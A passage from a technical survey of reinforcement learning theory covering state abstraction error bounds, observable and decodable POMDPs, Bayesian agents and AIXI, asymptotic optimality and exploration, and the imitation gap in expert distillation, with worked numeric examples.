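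The learner in the simulation also differed from the one in the proof. The researchers cut the bonus to about a ninth, let the horizon grow smoothly and stopped resetting the counts. With the original settings, the agent took far longer to improve.

### Summaries that can't predict their own future

Low distortion is a weaker requirement than being an information state. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) proposed using experience to learn a summary that predicts its own next value. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) proves that it is enough for histories with the same summary to have similar action values.

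Suppose that whenever two histories have the same summary, the optimal value of each action differs between them by at most ε. The designer can build an MDP whose states are the summaries, by averaging over the histories behind each one with any choice of weights. The best policy for this MDP then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in total discounted reward. The averaging causes an error of at most ε at each step, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the value of any action. One action may look too good by this amount and another too bad, so the agent may choose an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

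In one of Hutter's examples, four states form two groups, and the agent's actions make no difference. With γ = 0.9, one state in the first group earns nothing and always leads to the second group. The other earns 0.24 and leads there only half the time. Both have a total discounted reward of 4.74, so merging them causes no error, even though knowing only the group is not enough to predict the next reward or the next group.

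Merging histories that have the same best action isn't enough. Hutter gives a counterexample with two states and two actions, α and β, for an agent that counts only the next reward (γ = 0).

| | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better in both states, but an agent that merges the states and tries each action for a long time will wrongly prefer β. Repeating α keeps the agent in state 0 and earns 1/6 on average, while repeating β takes it to both states equally often and earns 1/4.

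If the merged histories share both the best action and its exact value, the agent loses nothing. Hutter left open how much it can lose when those values are only approximately equal.

Hutter's bound, averaged per step, is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε times the planning horizon, but the bound of Dong and colleagues is four times the distortion regardless of the horizon. Hutter's result covers every starting history and every choice of weights, including poor choices like that of the planner that weighted all states equally. Dong and colleagues bound only the long-run average for one particular learner.

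Hutter also shows that a finite summary of this kind exists for every environment. Divide the possible values of each action into small intervals, and merge all histories whose action values fall into the same intervals. If the agent may lose at most ε′ in total, the number of groups is at most

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^A

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 point out of 10, the bound is nine million abstract states. Halving the permitted loss multiplies the bound by 2^A, where A is the number of actions. That is a factor of four for two actions and about a thousand for ten. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rate for errors in the predicted reward, which shrink as S^(−1/A), where S is the number of abstract states.

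These groups depend on the optimal action values, and an agent that knew those values would already know what to do. Hutter acknowledges this and sees the result as a guide for learners that choose among many candidate summaries, since they need not reject a summary whose current value fails to predict its next one. The agent may also need far more memory than it takes to store the current group. Hutter does not require that the current group, the action and the new percept determine the next group, so the agent might have to keep its whole history to know which group it is in. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent always computes its next state from its current state, its action and the new percept.

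### When recent percepts are enough

One summary that any agent can update is a window containing its last few actions and observations. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, give a condition under which older percepts hardly matter. Take any two belief states *b* and *b′*, and let Ob and Ob′ be the observation probabilities they imply. The environment is *observable* with constant *g* > 0 if, at every step,

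‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ g ‖b − b′‖

where the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences. In other words, beliefs that differ a lot must lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has *g* = 0.5. Listening in the Tiger problem, with its 85% accuracy, has *g* = 0.7.

Now suppose an agent with a known model forgets everything up to some moment, adopts a uniform belief and updates it correctly from then on. Golowich and colleagues prove that after *t* more steps, the expected distance between its belief and the correct one is at most

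n (1 − g⁴)ᵗ

where *n* is the number of environment states. With *g* = 0.5 and 100 states, this falls below 0.01 after 143 steps. With a million states it takes 286 steps, only twice as many. An agent that remembers a window of this kind can therefore act almost as well as one with its full history, and the result requires nothing of the transition probabilities.

Such a window can still have a very large number of possible contents. An observable environment must have at least as many observations as states. With 100 observations and two actions, a window of 143 steps has about 10³²⁹ possible contents. The running time of Golowich and colleagues' planning algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, but much more slowly than an exponential. They prove that no algorithm can be substantially faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about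 how long certain logic problems take to solve.

Without observability, a short window can fail completely. In the previous section's corridor, the agent saw its goal only at the start. "Goal up" and "goal down" gave the same observations in every later cell, so *g* was zero.

A learner with little memory can fail even when any two states give different observations on average. Suppose the state consists of two bits, and at each step the sensor picks one at random and reports its position and value. All four states give different reports on average, but an equal mixture of 00 and 11 gives the same reports as an equal mixture of 01 and 10, so *g* is zero. If the world redraws the bits at every step while keeping them equal or unequal, an agent that learned at the start whether they were equal can't recover this from any later window. Golowich and colleagues prove, again assuming the Exponential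 Time Hypothesis, that planning can take time exponential in some power of the problem's size under the weaker condition that any two states give different observations.

In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) found a condition that covers the two-bit world. A POMDP is *decodable* with constant ρ if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In the two-bit world, each report fits two states. Guessing between them at random is right half the time, so ρ = 0.5.

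The agent makes such a guess after every observation. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that seven guesses in a row are wrong is below 1%. If the agent knew which guess was the latest correct one, it could forget everything before that guess and calculate its belief from the guessed state and the later percepts. It doesn't know which guess that is, so it keeps the recent actions, observations and guesses, together with the probability that each guess was the latest correct one.

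These probabilities can preserve information from long ago. In the two-bit world, an agent that knows the bits are equal assigns zero probability to any guess in which they differ. The summary therefore still shows that the bits are equal after the percept that revealed it has left the window.

Decodability has other advantages. Every observable POMDP is decodable, with a constant of at least some fixed multiple of *g*². Dobson and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best value of ρ efficiently, whereas finding the best value of *g* is NP-hard in general.

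Both papers assume a planner that knows the model, so they only suggest which summary a learner might use. If a window nearly determines the belief, it should also nearly determine the value of each action, and Dong and colleagues' learner could use the window as an agent state with low distortion. But the forgetting bound is an average over histories, while distortion depends on the worst case, so a few rare histories could still make the distortion large. Also, a learner that needs to try every action in each of 10³²⁹ agent states would never finish.

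### Few agent states or many

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse the choice between a coarse summary and a fine one in a simpler setting. The environment is an ordinary MDP, but the agent sees only which of *X* categories the current state belongs to. It acts for *K* episodes of *H* steps each. For an optimistic learning algorithm called UCBVI, they prove that after enough episodes the regret is at most of the order of

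ε K + H √(XAHK)

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the permanent error from merging states that differ. It depends on the largest difference in reward between two states in the same category, η_R, and the largest difference in their probabilities of leading to each category, η_P:

ε = H η_R + ½ H² η_P

The second term is the loss from learning, which grows with the number of categories but grows more slowly as the agent gains experience. The paper also proves that some environments force every agent with the same categories to incur both kinds of loss, though the lower bound on the learning loss is somewhat smaller than the second term.

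For example, suppose each episode has ten steps and there are two actions. A coarse set of 25 categories has a permanent error of 0.005 points per episode, and a fine set of 100 has no permanent error. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula gives these losses, in millions of points.

| Episodes | Coarse: permanent error | Coarse: learning | Coarse: total | Fine: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
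| 500 million | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 billion | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 billion | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The coarse set is better for the first two billion episodes, and the fine set is better after that. During the early period, another term in the full bound makes the fine set look even worse. If the coarse set's permanent error were twice as large, the fine set would catch up in a quarter of the time. The real crossing point would depend on the constants, but a fine set with no permanent error must eventually do better because its average loss keeps shrinking.

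An agent could also start with coarse categories and refine them later. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proposes refining them once the error from incomplete learning is comparable to the error from the categories. In the example, after 500 million episodes, the coarse agent loses about 0.005 points per episode to incomplete learning. It permanently loses the same amount to its coarse categories, so it would switch well before the two totals cross. In tests on small problems, agents could come close to the best possible performance even when their summaries discarded much of the detail.

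To apply such a rule, the agent needs to estimate how much reward it loses by using its categories, and its predictions may not reveal this. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent that chooses its categories by how well they predict future categories may keep a coarse set forever and lose reward at a constant rate, because the data it collects never contradict its choice.

Hutter suggests comparing each summary with a finer one. If splitting a state changes the estimated action values or the best action, the agent should keep the split. Kandemir and Çelikok use an existing algorithm, GOLF, which judges every candidate set of categories by how well it predicts the same quantity: the next reward plus the estimated value of what follows. They prove that if one of the candidates captures everything that matters for rewards and transitions, GOLF's regret grows only as the square root of the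 number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

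## Can a learner that remembers everything match one that knew the model from the start?

An agent with perfect memory and unlimited computing power is at a disadvantage if it doesn't know the rules of its environment, because it has to use some of its actions to learn them. It may eventually earn as much reward as an agent that always knew the rules, depending on how much it explores and whether the environment lets it recover from mistakes.

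### The informed agent, the Bayesian agent and AIXI

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), compares two agents that see only percepts and remember all of them. The *informed agent* also knows the true environment μ. The value of a policy π in μ, from history hₜ onwards, is its expected discounted reward:

V(π, μ | hₜ) = (1 − γ) E[rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …]

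Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps values in the same range. The informed agent follows the policy with the highest value:

π_μ = argmax over π of V(π, μ)

In the Tiger problem, an agent that knows the model from the start cannot see the tiger, so even a learner that matched this agent would earn less reward than an observer who sees the tiger.

The *Bayesian agent* has a class of candidate environments that includes μ. It gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. Let ν(h) be the probability that ν gives to the percepts in *h*, given the actions in *h*. The mixture ξ is the weighted average

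ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h)

and Bayes' rule updates the weights to w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h). The agent then acts as if the mixture were the true environment:

π_ξ = argmax over π of V(π, ξ), where V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

This calculation covers the agent's whole future, including anything it might learn. The agent therefore explores whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayesian agent whose class contains every computable environment. Its weights are

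w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. No program can compute K in general, and AIXI itself is also incomputable.

### Accurate predictions along one path

The mixture always gives the actual percepts at least a fixed fraction of their true probability:

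ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) μ(h)

This limits how often it can be wrong. Each time its predictions differ from the true probabilities, the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) tends to shrink, and it can't keep shrinking because it never falls below w(μ). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the limit that Solomonoff proved for predicting binary sequences. If we add up the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities over an infinite future, the total is at most about

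½ ln 2 × K(μ)

For an environment with a 100-bit program, the bound on the total squared error is about 35. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can make errors of that size at no more than about 3,500 steps. A similar result holds for agents, since the true environment and the mixture both take the agent's actions as given.

This guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. If two environments assign the same probabilities to the agent's percepts given its actions so far, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, even if they disagree completely about an action the agent has never tried. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns the true value of its own policy, but not necessarily the value of any other.

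*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a bandit problem in which an agent can predict perfectly and still miss the best action. One arm always gives a reward of 0.99. Of 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and the agent considers each of them equally likely to be the good one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Bayesian agent pulls the safe arm forever, because trying another arm would almost certainly lose 0.99 points at once, while finding the best arm would gain only 0.01 points per step. The agent always gets the reward it expects, but the informed agent gets slightly more at every step.

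### When some policy succeeds in every environment

Hutter proves that the Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the informed agent's as the agent's lifetime grows, provided that a single policy can achieve this in every candidate environment. Hutter calls such policies *self-optimising*.

The proof is short. Let Δ(ν) be the other policy's average loss per step in environment ν, compared with the agent that knows ν. Let L(ν) be the Bayesian agent's loss. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of its values, so the weighted average of its losses is as low as possible. No loss is negative, which gives

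w(μ) L(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) L(ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) Δ(ν)

Dividing by w(μ) gives a limit on its loss in the true environment:

L(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) Δ(ν) / w(μ)

If every Δ(ν) shrinks to zero, so does L(μ).

Ergodic MDPs are one class that meets the condition. In these, the agent sees the state, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. Hutter describes a policy that acts at random for about the first m^(2/3) of *m* steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. The random phase takes up about m^(−1/3) of the steps, and errors in the estimates add an average loss of about the same size, so the total average loss shrinks as m^(−1/3).

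This guarantee extends to the Bayesian agent, but dividing by the true environment's prior weight, w(μ), can make it very weak. If w(μ) is 0.001, the theorem guarantees that the Bayesian agent loses less than 0.1 points per step only once the other policy's loss is below 0.0001. Ignoring constants, that takes 10¹² steps. The Bayesian agent may do much better in practice.

This version of the theorem also uses a different Bayesian policy for each lifetime. Hutter extends it to a single policy with discounted rewards, but for ergodic MDPs the agent must become more far-sighted as it ages, for example by giving step *k* a weight of 1/k². A fixed discount factor does not meet this requirement. In the bandit problem, an agent with γ = 0.9 never finds it worthwhile to look for the better arm, however long it lives.

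### Traps

For some classes, no self-optimising policy exists. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example with two worlds, in which the first action determines every later reward.

| First action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 forever | 1 forever |
| 1 | 1 forever | 0 forever |

The informed agent knows which world it is in and has a value of 1 in both. A learner must choose before it has received any percept. If it chooses action 1 with probability *p*, its value is *p* in world A and 1 − *p* in world B. The lower of these values is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when *p* = ½. A learner that never chooses at random has a value of 0 in one of the worlds.

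A Bayesian agent chooses the action that succeeds in the more probable world. This is the best it can do on average, but if it is wrong, it can never recover. Both worlds are computable, so AIXI's class includes them and the self-optimising theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

A learner can also make many mistakes in an environment without traps. Suppose only one of *N* actions ever earns a reward. The learner can do no better than try them one by one, and in the worst case it makes *N* − 1 mistakes. If it takes 20 bits to specify the right action, *N* is about a million. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the correct answer after each mistake. The limit on its total error grows in proportion to the number of bits, while an agent's worst-case number of mistakes grows exponentially.

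*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that it is unfair to count a wrong first choice as an endless series of losses, since the learner had no information to guide it. It suggests comparing the learner with an informed agent in the same situation. If the first choice led into a trap, neither can earn anything from there, so the learner has made only one wrong decision.

### What it means to be optimal in the end

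Later definitions adopt this comparison. At each step they measure the gap between the best possible value from the learner's own history and the value of the learner's policy:

gap(t) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ)

A learner satisfies one of these definitions if it meets the condition in every environment of the class. The table also includes regret, which compares the learner with the best policy from the first step.

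| Notion | What must shrink to zero | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap, with probability 1 | Any loss beforehand, and traps |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of all gaps so far, with probability 1 | Also large gaps forever, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap at step *t* | Also large gaps forever, if their probability vanishes |
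| Sublinear regret | Regret divided by the number of steps | A total loss that grows without limit, but more slowly than time |

The first three notions can require an agent to walk into traps. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at every step and has never pressed a certain button. In one world the button leads to a reward of 1 forever, and in another to 0 forever. If its class includes both worlds, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press the button, because otherwise the gap would stay at 0.5 in the good world. In the bad world it then earns 0 forever but still counts as asymptotically optimal, since no policy can do better from there. A Bayesian agent that gives the bad world a weight of 90% isn't asymptotically optimal, but it has good reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it has an expected value of only 0.1 per step.

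### How much exploration is enough?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. For example, with γ = 0.9, consider a world where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. Playing "down" three times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36, so the agent must eventually stop doing this for its gap from the optimal value to shrink to zero. A second world is the same until that time, but afterwards three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for "down", starting with the third. The agent never finds this reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or less when it could be 0.81.

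Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to keep exploring. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that lists all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step *t*, it starts a burst of about log *t* random actions with probability 1/*t*. If its current model were causing large losses too often, some burst would eventually, by chance, follow the best policy for the true environment long enough to expose the error. The bursts become rare enough that the average loss from them shrinks to zero. With a fixed discount factor, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

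The answer depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it gives step *k* a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any step *t* half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2*t*. A hidden reward can then be worth seeking even if it takes *t* consecutive steps to unlock. An agent that kept searching for this long would spend a constant fraction of its time doing so, while one that stopped could miss the reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with this discounting.

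No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that simulates the policy to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 for every action except that one. The policy always gets 0, while an agent that knows the environment gets 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter argue that this matters mainly in adversarial environments, since the environment has to be about as complex as the agent it defeats. Leike describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is incomputable but can be approximated by a program. The program revises its answer for each action until the answer stops changing, but it cannot detect when that has happened.

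Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter note that the proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class.

### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can behave with an unfortunate prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. Then construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once it does anything else. For a small number ε, they define a new mixture, which they call the *dogmatic prior*:

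ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

This is still a valid prior for AIXI, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

If ε is 0.1, AIXI starts out about 91% sure that it will get no further reward if it departs from π. This probability doesn't change while AIXI follows π, because the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions. Departing has a value of at most about 0.09, since AIXI assigns a 91% probability to earning nothing and can earn at most 1 otherwise. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to have a value above 0.1.

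This could make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 point for each bit it predicts correctly. If its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right, it would earn an average of 1/3 of a point per step, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The exception is an agent that counts only the next reward. The threat of losing all later rewards doesn't affect it, and it learns to predict the bits.

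This result also weakens claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. That is true if AIXI and the score use the same prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that almost any computable policy, including doing nothing, can look nearly optimal depending on the choice of prior for the score.

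AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Two different policies must at some point choose different actions, and some environment in the class gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action at that point and 0 forever if it takes any other.

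Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. Their weights depend on the universal computer that measures program length, but requiring this computer and an ordinary one to be able to imitate each other with short programs would not exclude them all. With ε = 0.1, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the program in the other direction is also short if π is simple. As Leike and Hutter note, someone would also still have to choose the ordinary computer.

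Restricting the class of environments can remove the problem. In ergodic MDPs, a Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit is strongly asymptotically optimal, whatever positive weights it starts with.

### Exploring by sampling a model

A Bayesian agent can also avoid the problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which it picks one environment at random according to its current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment until most of the discounted future has passed, then updates its weights and picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The result covers random and partially observable environments and holds for every prior that gives each environment in the class positive weight.

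Suppose the agent has picked the environment ρ. If ρ has kept a substantial weight for a long time, it must predict almost the same percepts as the true environment μ along the paths that the agent takes. The agent regularly follows the best policies for both ρ and μ, because both keep being picked. The two environments must therefore nearly agree on the value of each policy. Writing π_ρ for the best policy in ρ, we get

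V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

The policy that the agent is following is therefore almost as good in the true environment as the informed agent's.

But the agent can lose a lot before this happens. In the bandit problem with 100 uncertain arms, the Bayesian agent that stays with the safe arm loses 1 point over the first 100 steps compared with the informed agent. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 wrong arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 points even if it spends only one step on each. It loses nothing after that, but its total reward doesn't catch up with the Bayesian agent's until about step 5,000. With γ = 0.9, rewards that far away count for almost nothing, so the Bayesian policy is better by the agent's own measure.

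Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a world where the agent can earn 0.5 per step or take a two-step detour that currently has no benefit. In other worlds of the class, the detour becomes beneficial at some later time. The agent can never rule out all of these worlds, so it keeps trying the detour. Each time, the gap between its value and the optimal policy's rises to at least 0.045 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. In 2016 they left open whether any policy that acts at random could be strongly asymptotically optimal in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in 2019 that such a policy can be, if its horizon is bounded.

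To guarantee sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues add an assumption that rules out traps. An environment is *recoverable* if an agent that has followed even the worst policy until step *t* can switch to the best one and expect nearly the same value as if it had followed the best one all along. The difference must shrink to zero as *t* grows. They also require the agent's horizon to grow more slowly than time. Under these conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a very strong assumption, because the agent must be able to undo its mistakes ever more quickly.

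Low regret doesn't guarantee that the gap vanishes. In a bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, an agent could pull the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would lose just 20 points in the first million steps, but with γ = 0.9 the gap would return to at least 0.1 each time it pulls the bad arm.

None of these results for Thompson sampling bounds how long learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think that general rates are probably impossible for such large classes. For smaller classes, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of steps at which an optimistic agent's value is more than a given amount below the best possible. Such an agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that still fits its history. In a finite class of deterministic environments, it either earns the reward it predicted or rules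 out at least one environment, so its prediction can fail only a limited number of times.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

AIXI is deterministic, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it is not strongly asymptotically optimal under any prior when discounting is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single agents, understates this problem by attributing the failure to bad priors. It suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, but Thompson sampling gives only optimality in mean.

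*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than total reward and notes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a wide range of environments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent can come close to the informed agent's value without modelling the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward from taking each action and then following its own policy. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the informed agent's eventually stays below any chosen ε if AIQI's settings are fine enough. The proof also requires one of the predictors AIQI considers to be exactly right about its future rewards, which depend on its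 own behaviour.

The gap doesn't shrink to zero, because the agent never stops acting at random. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires the agent to act at random on at most one step in a thousand. The agent must also predict its rewards over 66 steps and distinguish at least 1,000 levels of total reward.

These settings also show how long such a guarantee can take to have any effect. In the world where three "downs" in a row unlock a higher reward, suppose the agent's predictions favour "up" until it discovers that reward. Until then, it plays "down" with probability 0.0005 at each step, so it would take about eight billion steps on average to play "down" three times in a row.

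Kim and Lee use the same method to repair an earlier proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that learns models of both its environment and its own policy. The original proof by Catt and colleagues relied on assumptions they had not justified. The new proof adds a small amount of random exploration and avoids those assumptions.

The discounted version of the self-optimising theorem applies to Hutter's Bayesian agent even if someone else chose the past actions, as long as some policy could succeed from the resulting histories. AIQI has no such guarantee, because it learns the value of continuing with whatever policy produced its data. If that policy was someone else's, AIQI may choose actions that would be good only if the other agent took over afterwards. Kim and Lee construct environments where this happens and AIQI stays well below the informed agent's value, although another policy reaches that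 value.

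## Can an observer who sees the true state teach the agent?

The learners in the previous section learned only from their own histories. In practice, designers often train an agent in a simulator, which tracks the true state at every step. A walking robot may have only a camera in use, but during training the designer can look up the exact position and speed of every joint. The designer can therefore first train an observer that sees the state, which is usually easier, and then train the agent to copy the observer's actions. This method is called *expert distillation*, with the observer as the teacher and the agent as the student. It has worked well in autonomous driving and robotics, but it can fail badly.

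### Copying an observer who has nothing to find out

In the Tiger problem, the teacher opens the prize door at once. The student can't see the tiger, so it sees the teacher open each door half the time. The closest it can come to imitating this is to pick a door at random, which has an expected reward of −45. The best policy based on histories earns about 5, but it begins by listening, which the teacher never does. More demonstrations would not help, because an observer who sees the state never acts only to gather information.

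The student would do badly even if the designer made it listen first. When the student hears the tiger on the left, the teacher opens the right-hand door 85% of the time and the left-hand door 15% of the time. A student that matches these proportions picks the prize door with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so its expected reward is 7.45 − 25.5, or about −18. Always opening the right-hand door in this case would give −6.5, and listening again would be better than that.

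Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. If the student sees only *o*, which may include its history, the policy that best matches the teacher is

π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

where the average covers all the states in which the student sees *o* during training. They call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*.

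Averaging the teacher's actions can produce behaviour that makes no sense in any state. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, with its goal equally likely to be at either end. Suppose each end is ten squares away and the agent can see only one square in each direction. It should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so it goes left half the time and right half the time. An agent that copies this average steps left or right at random until it can see an end, and needs 91 steps on average.

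### Testing the imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues tested the effect in a game with several doors. The first door opens with a long code, which is the same in every episode, and opening it earns 1 point. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, earns 2 points, and the rest lose 2. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. A student that copies the teacher picks at random among the doors without a code, and if there are four doors in total, it loses 0.67 points on average. The student's best policy is to enter the code every time.

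The experiment compared 15 training methods, using 50 versions of each with randomly chosen settings. The table gives the expected reward of the best of ten versions after about 300,000 steps.

| Training method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| Methods based on recorded demonstrations | −0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 |
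| ADVISOR | 1 |

An agent trained only by reinforcement learning avoided the bad doors but did not find the code. Training the agent by imitation first made its results worse, because it then had to unlearn what it had copied.

The paper's own method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely to imitate the teacher and measures how far this policy still is from the teacher in each situation. Where the distance *d* is small, the main policy copies the teacher, and where it is large, the main policy learns from rewards. The weight on copying is e^(−αd), where α is a constant. This suits the game because a student can learn a fixed code by copying, but can't learn that way which of the other doors is good this time.

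The researchers designed this game to expose the gap. In a more ordinary task, a simulated robot had to find a certain kind of object in a home. Imitation succeeded in 13.6% of trials and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. ADVISOR learned faster than either but ended at 29.9%, no better than reinforcement learning.

The size of the gap depends on how much more the teacher sees. In a two-dimensional version of the search for the goal, students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but their performance fell sharply when the teacher saw even slightly farther. *IGDrivSim* (2024) reports a similar result for a maze, where the imitator learned the best policy when the expert had the same view, whether full or partial, but not when the expert saw more.

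Language models show the same effect when they learn from a copy of themselves that has extra information. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a copy that could see a reference solution rescued 77% of failed attempts, while the student rescued 37%. But the student can learn only the average of what the copy would do across all the solutions the copy might have been shown. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) gives the teacher a close-up of the relevant part of an image. The student can't learn by imitation how to get that close-up, and it used its tools less often after training.

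A perfect teacher may even teach nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the student writes a string of *T* bits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student starts by writing random bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats that bit throughout, so it always succeeds. Until the student writes its last bit, that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's average advice is to choose at random, which the student already does. With ten bits, the student still succeeds in about one of every 512 attempts, although it could always succeed by repeating its first bit.

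One remedy is to train the teacher on only the information that the student can also recover, as *RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) do. The student can then copy the teacher's behaviour, but this restriction can remove the teacher's advantage. In the Tiger problem, such a teacher would itself have to learn to listen, which is the learning problem the designer hoped to avoid. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead keeps the expert's demonstrations and adds a prior assumption about the cost of exploring, so that the agent can weigh exploration against copying.

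### When copying works better than learning from rewards

Distillation should work when the student can nearly always infer the state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study a world in which each observation reveals the state with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise be misleading. The student acts on its last *L* observations and actions. If the state changes deterministically, its loss compared with the teacher is at most

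O(δ) + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where *H* is the number of steps, *S* is the number of states and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The first term arises mainly in the early steps, before the student has worked out the state. The second is the effect of the limited window. With 100 states, 100 steps and δ = 0.01, it is far above 1 for a window of three, but below 0.01 for a window of ten.

When the state changes at random, a longer window may not help. In the extreme case, the world picks a new state at every step, so earlier observations give no information about the current one. If the student misreads 1% of the states, it will probably act differently from the teacher at least once in 100 steps, however much it remembers. Song and colleagues prove that this error can be unavoidable, in which case the student can't copy the teacher exactly. They don't show that it would get more reward by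 learning from rewards instead.

Their experiments address that question with simulated walking robots that see only camera images. Without noise in the motors, students that could consult the teacher in situations they reached themselves did best in all three tasks, and they learned faster than agents trained by reinforcement learning from images alone. When the researchers added random noise to every motor command, reinforcement learning overtook distillation at higher noise levels. Giving the agent more frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

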